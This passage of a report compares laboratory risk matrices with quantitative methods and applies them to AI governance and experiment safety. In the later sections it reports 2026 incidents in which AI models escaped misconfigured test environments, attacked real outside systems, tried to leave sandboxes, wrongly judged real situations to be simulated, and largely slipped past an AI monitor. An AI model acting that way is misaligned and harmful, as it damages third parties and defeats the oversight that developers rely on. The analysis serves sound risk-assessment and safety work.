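|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood only | Low | High | Reduce 100-fold | 1 in 210 | 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 24 |
| Hood and valve | Low | High | Reduce tenfold | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 570 |
| Hood, valve and alarm | Low | High | Tolerable | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 840,000 to 1 in 5,200 |

Baybutt gives 1 in 10,000 per year as an example of the highest acceptable risk of death for one person at a facility. With only the hood, the whole range is above that limit, so the experiment should not start, however unsure the student is about the inputs. On the linear table, the same experiment is low risk and can go ahead. Adding the valve brings the risk close to the limit, with about 60% of the simulated values above it. Adding the alarm as well reduces that to about 11%, and a supervisor could reasonably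 approve the work.

The methods also give different priorities for what to fix. As shown earlier, the linear table ranks a 60% yearly chance of a headache from a leaking fitting above the collapse. The estimate implies about 125 headaches for every death, and few people would accept a death to prevent 125 headaches.

The weighted table correctly flags the experiment before the controls are applied. As with the hydrofluoric acid, it still rates the risk high afterwards, even though the controls here reduce the risk by a factor of about 300.

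Baybutt's grid leads to much the same decisions as the ranges, so a matrix can be repaired well enough to handle this case. But to choose a row, the assessor must first do the multiplication that gives the chance of a death. The repaired matrix is therefore more accurate than the usual kind but no longer much quicker than an estimate.

#### A curve of loss against probability

The same simulation can cover every outcome at once. Each repetition becomes an imaginary year in which the hood might stop and the student might collapse. The computer adds up the harm in each year, then counts how many years had at least a given level of harm. Krisper recommends plotting the result as a loss exceedance curve. The illustrative figures here and in the earlier example give about a 60% chance per year of at least a headache, 5% of at least a collapse, 0.5% of at least one death and under 0.1% of several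 deaths.

A loss exceedance curve shows the chance of a loss of each size or greater, so the assessor doesn't have to choose which accident to rate. The institution draws a second curve showing the losses it would accept, such as the largest loss it would tolerate at a 10% chance and at a 50% chance. If the first curve is above the second at any point, the experiment needs more controls.

### Fault trees and bow-ties

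Like a matrix, the estimate above covers only one cause. Krisper admits that quantitative methods can't easily reveal a missing factor either. A fault tree helps because the assessor starts from the accident and works backwards through everything that could cause it. If several things must all go wrong, the assessor multiplies their chances. If any one of them is enough, the assessor adds the chances, which is accurate as long as they are small.

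The Society's what-if table also lists a leak while the student is working at a hood with the front raised to 30 inches. Suppose this has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a collapse:

- Without the valve: 4.8% from the hood stopping + 0.5% from the leak = 5.3%
- With the valve: 0.15% + 0.5% = 0.65%

The valve makes a hood failure about 30 times less dangerous but the whole experiment only about eight times safer. The laboratory should therefore spend any further money on the leak. The Society suggests an interlock that restricts how far the hood can open while gas is flowing. With the valve and the alarm but no interlock, the chance of a death is now about 1 in 15,000 per year, which is still within the limit but much closer to it than before.

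Multiplying failure probabilities is accurate only if the failures are independent. If the valve fails 3% of the time and the alarm independently fails 10% of the time, both fail 0.3% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance that both fail because nobody has maintained them, the total rises to about 1.3%, roughly four times as high.

A bow-tie diagram needs no numbers. The moment when control is lost, here carbon monoxide escaping into the room, goes in the middle. The causes, such as a power cut or a loose fitting, go on the left, each with the barriers that should stop it. The consequences go on the right, with whatever would limit the harm, such as the alarm or a colleague who notices the collapse. A student can draw one on a whiteboard and see straight away if a cause has no barrier. But the diagram doesn't show how well a barrier works, so a broken alarm looks the same as a working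 one.

### What if the numbers are invented?

An obvious objection is that nobody knows how often the hood will stop. For a novel experiment, a made-up range can be as unreliable as a band while looking more scientific. Talbot notes that Monte Carlo simulations need enough data and that someone still has to interpret the results. Goerlandt and Reniers add that risk curves can misleadingly seem to include all the uncertainty, when poor assumptions don't show up in them. For example, careful scientists multiplied their factors to produce the influenza estimates in the previous section, and their results were tens of millions of times apart.

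Ranges are useful even when they are guesses, because an assessor can test whether the decision depends on them. In the gas example, if all three ranges were twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, more than 90% of the simulated values with only the hood would still be above the limit. The assessor can also see which guess matters most. More than half of the spread in the result comes from the chance that a collapse is fatal, which depends heavily on how soon someone finds the student, so the laboratory can act now by banning people from working alone.

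Neither advantage helps if the probability could plausibly be anywhere from one in a million to one in ten. A simulation would only make the same uncertainty look more precise. In that case the evidence rating is "weak", and the laboratory should find out more or run the reaction at a much smaller scale first.

Rozell's other option, expert review without scores, suits this situation. The reviewers describe what could go wrong, what would prevent it and what they don't know, then approve, change or refuse the experiment. Klane suggests starting with a premortem, in which the group assumes the experiment has killed someone and asks what caused it. This stops anyone from ending the discussion with "it won't happen". But reviewers have the same biases as people who fill in matrices, and without numbers it is harder to check later whether they were right.

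None of these critics or defenders reports a trial in which laboratories using ranges had fewer accidents than laboratories using matrices. Krisper thinks people should judge each method by how well it predicts, but concedes that years can pass before an accident provides feedback. The mathematical case against matrices is strong, but the argument that their replacements lead to better decisions rests on worked examples like the one above, which anyone can choose to suit their argument.

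### Which method for which experiment?

The choice depends mostly on how bad the worst credible outcome is and how much anyone knows about its likelihood:

| Experiment | Reasonable method |
|---|---|
| Familiar work that can't seriously hurt anyone | Standard controls, or a matrix with numerical bands |
| Familiar work that could kill someone | A short estimate with ranges, plus a fault tree if it relies on several safeguards |
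| Expensive or frequently repeated work with good records | Monte Carlo simulation and a loss exceedance curve |
| Work with many causes and barriers that staff need to understand | A bow-tie diagram |
| New work with almost no data | Expert review without scores, then a small-scale trial |
| Work that could harm people outside the building | Independent review whatever the likelihood, with a written estimate and a rating of its evidence |

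Klane recommends combining methods and warns that searching for the perfect one can keep a laboratory from starting its risk assessment. A laboratory can still use a matrix for initial sorting, provided a severity override first removes experiments that could cause severe harm, before anyone considers how likely that harm is.

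## Where are likelihood and severity ratings used for AI?

AI developers and regulators rate likelihood and severity, but mostly for whole models or finished services. No major developer appears to have published a risk matrix for deciding whether an individual AI experiment may run.

A risk rating depends on whether it is for a model, a deployment or an experiment. If a model is good at finding security flaws in software, a rating of the model has to cover whatever anyone might do with it. A rating of a deployment covers the model in one product with particular users, such as a coding assistant that only ten vetted companies can use. A rating of an experiment covers one planned piece of research, such as leaving the model alone overnight with a copy of a bank's software to see if it can break in. That experiment could be safe on an isolated computer but reckless on one connected to the internet,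 even though the model is the same.

### Models: the EU's code of practice

The European Union has come closest to officially approving risk matrices for AI. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers models, not the AI systems built from them, but companies must still consider what software other people might use the model in.

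Measure 3.4 requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. It can express the estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats". The code gives three examples:

- a one-word score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"
- a quantitative matrix, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros

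The second example has all the same problems as a laboratory form that uses words without numbers. The third has no time period, and with tenfold ranges for likelihood and severity, its expected loss could still vary by a factor of 100.

The same measure requires "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", which is hard to reconcile with a one-word answer such as "unlikely". If the word summarises a better calculation, the company might as well report the calculation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance, because companies often skip working out how a model could lead to harm. That seems right about the modelling, but the estimation is less of an advance if its result is reported only as "unlikely".

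Under Measure 4.1, though, the company decides whether it can release the model mainly by using tiers defined by what the model can do, rather than the matrix. The tiers must be measurable and may include risk estimates. The company must consider its risk estimates when it decides, and leave a safety margin for mistakes, such as tests that miss some of what the model can do. It must judge whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable. A matrix is little help with the overall risk, because risk levels can't be added together.

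The AI Act is binding, but the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show compliance in other ways, the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may still indicate the norms that will shape expectations of AI developers worldwide.

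### Models: capability thresholds

The largest developers have mostly classified models by capability threshold. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including biological and chemical ones, and defines two levels of capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could introduce completely new ones.

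A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It does mention likelihood and severity. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over a model. But the framework has no grid. It sorts models into capability tiers, which for chemical and biological weapons are roughly:

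| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offer little more than a search engine does, or give minor help to experts |
| 2 | Give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat |
| 3 | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |

None of the tiers includes the number of people who might try this, their chance of success or the number of deaths.

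Anthropic used to have a similar system. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes the new version as a voluntary framework that should make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports. Its notes on the AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. Unlike a level, a risk report can include an argument about likelihood, and it can go to external reviewers.

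Google DeepMind introduced thresholds of its own in 2024, under the name "critical capability levels".

#### How a threshold differs from a cell in a matrix

A threshold depends on what a model can do, while a likelihood rating depends on what people (or the model) will probably do with that ability. A model stays in the same tier whether its developer releases it to everyone or to ten vetted companies, although misuse is much more likely in the first case. A threshold alone is therefore not enough to rate a deployment or an experiment.

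The advantage of a capability threshold is that nobody has to guess the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Developers can test many capabilities before release, and a model that crosses the threshold gets stronger safeguards even if everyone involved thinks misuse is unlikely. In this respect, a threshold resembles the severity overrides that some universities use.

Unlike under Drexel University's criteria, missing evidence was a reason for caution under OpenAI's threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. By September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, the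 first of its models to do so, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Thresholds still share several flaws with matrices. Their boundaries are just as sharp, so two nearly identical models can get different safeguards. Assessors can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help or how many systems are "many". Tiers are also ordinal, and there is no indication that Tier 2 for cyberattacks is as dangerous as Tier 2 for biological weapons.

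The top tier, like the top severity band on many matrices, has no upper limit. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Tier 3 in the OpenAI governance framework is worded almost identically, and there is no Tier 4. A successor to Astra could therefore be far more dangerous and still get the same rating. The EU code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so Astra seems to need a fourth cyber tier.

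### Deployments: NAVER's matrix

NAVER, a South Korean internet company, publishes a matrix with no likelihood axis. *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) uses it to rate services, such as an AI shopping agent, because the same model can pose different risks in different services. One axis is the service's impact, high or low, on the people and values NAVER wants to protect, including physical safety, economic value and freedom from unjust discrimination. The other is where and how widely people use the service. It separates a "special domain", which covers the areas Korean law treats as high-impact, from a general domain, which NAVER divides into broad and narrow uses.

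The resulting levels are:

- High: a special-domain service with a high impact. NAVER assesses the impact before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards.
- Notable: a special-domain service with a low impact, or a general one with a high expected impact. NAVER sets up suitable safety measures in advance.
- Low: a general service with a narrow use and a low impact. NAVER sets up basic measures, then responds to problems and makes improvements after launch.

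Without a likelihood axis, a service with a 1-in-10 chance of seriously hurting someone gets the same level as one with a 1-in-10,000 chance, if the harm and domain are the same. But the framework refers to "expected" impact, so some assessors might factor in likelihood without writing it down, while others might leave it out.

The earlier version, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (2024), had a different grid for the risk of people misusing AI systems. It crossed the type of use, general or special, with the "need for safety guardrails". Teams were supposed to judge that need by calculating the probability of risks. This is circular, like the university forms that define likelihood by how urgently someone must act. A special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails fell in a cell marked "do not deploy". The 2026 matrix has no such cell, and even its highest level leads only to an assessment.

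### Deployments: a score built from 64 factors

Many other organisations rate the likelihood and impact of risks in their AI projects from 1 to 5. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, a paper from the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Murphy and Matthews (2026) try to make those ratings less subjective. They write mainly for organisations outside the technology industry, and they rate specific uses of AI, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool.

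Their idea is to replace the question "How likely is a biased decision?" with questions that have checkable answers. Has anyone tested the system for bias? How often have bias incidents happened before? How many people does it affect? They list 64 such factors in seven categories. Each relevant factor adds one point to a rating that starts at 1, so a system with many users and data that is both very sensitive and very valuable gets an impact of at least 4. The score is then:

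risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

The checklist's questions are useful because an executive can verify whether a bias test took place, but not a likelihood rating of 2 that is only a hunch. They could also remind a team of something it had forgotten.

The arithmetic is worse than that of an ordinary matrix. Controls are also rated from 1 to 5, and a 5 makes the last term zero. Here are three systems:

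| System | Likelihood | Impact | Controls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous, weakest controls | 5 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Most dangerous, best controls | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Most trivial, weakest controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The most dangerous system possible scores lower than a trivial one if somebody rates its controls 5, so anyone who wants to launch it can lower its score by rating the controls optimistically. Even the weakest possible controls take 20% off the score.

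Like the CDC's scoring tool, counting factors adds quantities that should be multiplied. Leaking very sensitive data about ten million people is far worse than leaking it about ten, but the difference adds only one point. A system with only one relevant factor gets a 2, even if that factor is the ability to act without supervision in an operating theatre. Murphy and Matthews call the count a guideline and expect assessors to adjust it, but that brings back the judgement they wanted to reduce. The method may also count some controls twice, since a bias test can both lower the likelihood rating and raise the rating for controls.

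Murphy and Matthews did not test the framework, and they acknowledge that it still needs empirical validation. Their claim that it makes assessors more consistent is plausible, but it rests on research about breaking down judgements in general. A simple trial would ask two groups to rate the same ten AI projects, give only one group the list of factors, and compare how far each group's ratings spread. This would measure only consistency, but following the projects and counting the incidents would show whether the ratings were accurate.

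The paper also relies on a 2025 US executive order and action plan that call for AI to be objective and free from ideological bias. Those passages are about what AI systems produce, and they don't obviously require anything of the people who rate an AI system's risks.

### Experiments: rules and written arguments

The published procedures for AI experiments mostly use lists of activities or written arguments. The most detailed ones are OpenAI's, which it tightened in 2026 after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the requirements for research work:

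| Research work | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Running code that a model wrote, or other untrusted code | Stronger isolation in a "sandbox" |
| Reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model | Automated monitoring |
| Any use of Astra with tools | Automated monitoring |
| Any work with Astra or specialised cyber models, and all other cyber-related work | The strictest security safeguards |

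The safeguards here don't depend on anyone choosing a likelihood band, so people can't avoid them by choosing "rare". If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

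OpenAI's list of hazards had gaps, as other such lists do. The company focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, so other training and research with tools could go unmonitored. OpenAI has since expanded the list.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term goal is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risk. 卜, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case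 then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

This is a better check than many laboratory forms provide. People outside the team that wants to do the work give the second opinion, and disagreements are recorded rather than averaged out. However, the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and the procedure is for whole frontier training runs. It would be a very slow way to approve an afternoon-long test of a small agent, and OpenAI doesn't propose using it for that.

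OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. The main safeguard during research is containing models in sandboxes, while external deployment needs protection against misuse by large numbers of people. This supports rating each stage separately, since a good safeguard at one stage may do nothing at another.

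### Putting numbers on AI risk

Assessors can also estimate likelihood and severity directly as numbers instead of using bands or tiers, which has the advantages and problems already described for laboratories. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear power plants, and some researchers want to adapt it to AI. The assessor traces each path from a hazard to a harm, estimates the chance of each step, and combines the paths into an overall estimate of risk.

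For people who misuse a model, the simplest version is:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The risk from the model is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. Suppose 200 groups a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack, 2% succeed, and each success costs €5 million. A new model raises the chance of success to 5% for any group that uses it. If the developer releases it to the public, every group uses it and another 100 are tempted to try. If the developer restricts it to vetted customers, only five of the original groups get hold of it. All these numbers are invented:

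| Situation | Successful attacks per year | Expected loss per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 4 | €20 million | |
| Public release | 15 | €75 million | €55 million |
| Vetted customers only | 4.15 | €20.75 million | €0.75 million |

The public release adds more than 70 times as much expected loss as the restricted one, although the model and its capability tier are the same. A capability test can help estimate only one of the inputs, the rise from 2% to 5%. Estimates of the number of attackers and the damage have to come from other sources, such as police records or insurance claims.

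Those sources exist for ordinary cybercrime, but there are hardly any for a model that escapes its developer's control. A chain of guesses about such an escape could be as far off as the estimates for escaped influenza viruses, although critics could again see which guesses it depends on.

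## What do the flaws imply for a matrix that classifies AI experiments?

An AI company could use a chemistry department's grid to rate individual experiments, but the grid's flaws would remain. Some would matter more because the harm from an AI experiment can range from a wasted afternoon of computing time to damage to companies that never agreed to take part.

### Two experiments on a laboratory grid

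In hypothetical experiment A, a coding agent (a model that can run programs and use other tools) reorganises a store of training data. It has a 60% chance of corrupting some files, which would cost $10,000 to restore. In hypothetical experiment B, a more capable agent tries to break into a copy of a payment network. The copy is supposed to be isolated, but the agent has a 0.1% chance of getting out and doing $1 billion of damage to real businesses.

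The American Chemical Society attaches no dollar amounts to its severity bands, so assume that $10,000 is "minor" and $1 billion is "high". Its tables have no band for 0.1% either, so the assessor has to round up to "rare":

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 60% | 0.1% |
| Loss | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected loss | $6,000 | $1 million |
| Linear table | 2 × 3 = 6 Medium | 4 × 1 = 4 Low |
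| Weighted table | 5 × 3 = 15 Medium | 20 × 1 = 20 High |

On the linear table, the team running A has to take corrective action, while the team running B only has to monitor and manage, even though B's expected loss is about 167 times as large. Suppose the company has one engineer free for a week, and that engineer could halve the chance of either accident. Working on A would save $3,000 on average, and working on B would save $500,000.

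The 0.1% is a guess, but B would still be the larger risk if the guess were far too high. At 1 in 100,000, B's expected loss is $10,000, and it drops below A's only when the chance is less than about 1 in 167,000. Even if expected loss is the wrong measure, A would be the worse risk at 0.1% only if a $1 billion loss were less than 600 times as bad as a $10,000 one, though it is 100,000 times as large.

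The weighted table ranks experiments A and B correctly and assigns B to strict oversight, but it doesn't show how far apart their expected losses are. A third experiment with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would score 20, the same as B, although its expected loss of $1 billion would be a thousand times larger. Experiment A would also score 20 if the chance of corrupted files rose from 60% to 95%, because an almost certain minor loss scores 5 × 4, even though its expected loss would be only $9,500.

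### The incidents of 2026

These examples assume the chance of an escape is known, but a real assessor has to estimate it. Several incidents in 2026 show how such estimates can go wrong.

AI developers test their models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during such exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. In the case that concerns Anthropic most, software the model had published ran on 15 outside systems.

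The outside company Irregular had built all the exercises involved, and it did the same work for Anthropic's competitors. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Irregular attributed those incidents to the same security issues. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, another Irregular client, also got out of their test environments.

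None of these accounts mentions a risk matrix, but they are useful here because the people involved relied on an assumption that any assessor would probably have written on the form.

Such incidents also seem to be rare. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had hacked third parties during its own evaluations.

### What a rating that assumed isolation would have missed

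Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) states that neither company knew about the configuration error until Anthropic found it that month. It also acknowledges that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". An assessor who read the design documents would have seen the network described as isolated and had little reason to doubt it.

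The earlier formula for a flawed safety argument also applies to faulty network isolation. Suppose the chance of harm to an outsider is one in a million if the isolation works, but there is a 2% chance that somebody has connected the environment by mistake and a 30% chance that the model then attacks an outsider. The possible mistake raises the chance of harm to about 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. An assessor who assumed the isolation worked would report a chance about 6,000 times too low.

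On the American Chemical Society's scale, both figures are "rare". The difference shows up when the company rates a whole programme of tests. Here are 20 tests with the same numbers, if an attack on an outsider has a severity of 4:

| The 20 test environments | Chance of at least one attack | Expected attacks | Linear table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor assumes that all are isolated | 1 in 50,000 | 0.00002 | 4 Low |
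| Each has its own 2% chance of being connected | 11% | 0.12 | 8 High |
| A single error, with a 2% chance, connects all of them | 2% | 0.12 | 4 Low |

The shared error gets the lower rating, although it would lead to about six attacks at once. The 2026 incidents looked more like the last row, since problems at one supplier affected four developers. If each developer had filled in its own form, no single form would have shown that all four were affected.

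Even the actual record could support a low rating. In July, Anthropic found attacks in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, which would be "rare" for a single run. The rating for the whole batch would be "almost certain", because at that rate 141,006 independent runs have about a 99.8% chance of including at least one attack. In August, the company found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. That makes seven runs out of 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million.

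If the isolation might fail, an assessor would need to know how likely a model is to attack someone when the network is open, and none of these rates measures that.

Checking the network would not have prevented every incident. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents it was testing had targeted real people and organisations. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the institute as saying it had intentionally allowed internet access. An assessor there would have known about that access and could still have misjudged what the models would do.

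### Where the comparison with a laboratory fails

Hydrofluoric acid behaves the same way in every bottle, so a laboratory's experience with it stays useful for decades. A new version of a model can behave quite differently from the last one. After the incidents, Anthropic put its models through simulated exercises. In one, the only way to capture the flag was to go outside the permitted targets. In another, the model could finish an ordinary coding task only by getting past the edge of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs:

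| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Linear table, if severity is 4 | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 8 High | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8 High | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 12 Critical | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8 High | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 8 High | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 8 High | 0% |

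A rating based on Opus 4.8 would have been too low for Mythos 5, and one based on Mythos 5 would have been too high for its successor. How the models rank also depends on the task. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did slightly worse than Opus 5 in the hacking exercise.

An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in practice, so these percentages are not accident rates. They are better evidence that versions differ than of how dangerous any one version is.

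Experience with weaker models is even less useful. Suppose a company has run 3,000 hacking tests without an incident. By the earlier arithmetic, that would normally put the accident rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the earlier models were too weak to break into anything, they would have produced the same clean record on an open network, so the record doesn't show whether the isolation works. More capable models aren't always more dangerous, though. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable of the models it compared, and Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5.

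If all 3,000 tests used the same environment, they tested its configuration only once, whereas a chemist who repeats a reaction 3,000 times sets up the glassware each time. A single correctly configured environment rules out only a configuration error rate above 95%.

The controls also differ. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it can be, so the test relies mainly on containment. A chemist doesn't need to turn off the fume hood to measure how toxic a gas is. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the first three incidents.

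A model's output can also weaken a control. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, itself an AI model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and about 50% when it couldn't. The model's mistaken conclusion made an attack more likely and the monitor less likely to notice it, so an assessor can't treat the two failures as independent.

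The harm in these incidents fell on outsiders, but the American Chemical Society's severity bands mostly cover harm to the institution and its staff. An assessor could count a break-in at another company as damage to the institution's reputation, but that is a poor measure of the harm to those whose data was stolen. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have the same problem, so the difference between AI experiments and laboratory work is one of degree here.

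AI experiments are in some ways easier to assess than laboratory ones. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for past accidents, while no chemistry department has a recording of everything its students did. AI experiments are also easier to repeat. Anthropic's figures for the hacking exercise come from 150 runs. The cyanide laboratory uses its bath monthly, so it would need more than twelve years to reach that number.

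Developers can replay a near miss. In one incident, an Anthropic research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model many times from the same point, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the attempts. Someone who had seen only the original run might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

A model may act differently when it concludes that a test is fake. In every simulated hacking run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. It was right about the simulation, so the rate of severely harmful actions might be different on the real internet. But it had also wrongly concluded that the situation was fake during the real incident.

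### What a better form would include

#### Severity if containment fails

A severity override would send experiment B to review however unlikely an escape was, but only if the assessor rated severity as if containment had already failed. The experiment uses a copy of a payment network, and nothing inside the copy is real, so an assessor who rated only the planned exercise would find no severe outcome and the override would not apply.

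This makes the override very broad, because a model that is good at hacking could do serious damage in almost any experiment that gives it tools. To keep the number of reviews manageable, reviewers could approve a test environment once and allow similar runs in it until something changes, much as a laboratory certifies a safety cabinet rather than each culture that goes into it.

#### Assumptions that void the rating

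The form should list the facts that the rating depends on, with a way to check each one. For experiment B, these might be:

- The test machines can't reach the internet. An engineer tried to connect from inside before the first run, and failed.
- No name or address in the fictional scenario belongs to a real organisation.
- The instructions list the systems that the model may attack.
- The model is the version that the team assessed, with the same safeguards switched on or off.
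- A monitor is watching and can stop the run.

If an assumption behind the rating turns out to be false, the rating no longer applies and the runs stop until someone makes a new rating. The American Chemical Society similarly recommends that chemists pause when they find unexpected conditions and check whether the work needs further analysis.

Several items on the list come from the incidents. In some of the exercises, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers were not fully aligned on the test procedures and safeguards. Signing the same list would have given both sides a chance to notice their differences.

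The connection test probably reduces risk the most for the effort it takes. If it catches 90% of configuration errors, it cuts the 2% chance of an open network to 0.2%, and the chance of an attack in one test from 0.6% to 0.06%. As a second check, Anthropic now has monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

#### Who does the rating

The rater should be someone who neither wants the experiment's results nor built its test environment. Bringing in an outside company isn't enough, since Irregular was one and the fault was in its own test environment.

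Anthropic's accounts of the incidents suggest why a second opinion helps. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, before the review had begun.

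An outside rater needs access as well as independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR. They relied solely on the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. A reviewer with only a report can find a weak argument but can't check whether a network cable is plugged in. For the incidents themselves, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts and let its employees share confidential information. In October, it also gave METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, as Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

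#### A limit on the total

Ratings such as "medium" and "low" can't be added together, so a company that wants to limit its total risk needs numbers. Suppose it accepts $2 million of expected losses a year from all its experiments. Experiment A uses 0.3% of that allowance, and experiment B uses half. The trillion-dollar experiment would use 500 times the allowance, so the company can't run it unless somebody makes it much safer.

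These figures are for one run of each experiment. If the team plans 1,000 runs of B, the expected loss is $1 billion.

Shared safeguards need their own entry in the matrix. If 500 experiments depend on one environment, and an error in it would almost certainly lead to an attack, a 2% chance of an error means about a 2% chance of an attack. A company that accepts only a 1% chance has to improve the environment, because stricter limits on each experiment won't bring the risk down to 1%.

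Running experiments in stages limits the damage from a shared error. A team could do 50 runs and read the logs before starting the other 9,950. This works only if somebody reads the logs. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

#### A new rating for each version

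A rating should expire when the model changes, because even small changes can matter. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable. Anthropic's tests at the time showed only a small difference in behaviour, within the normal variation between training runs. It now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

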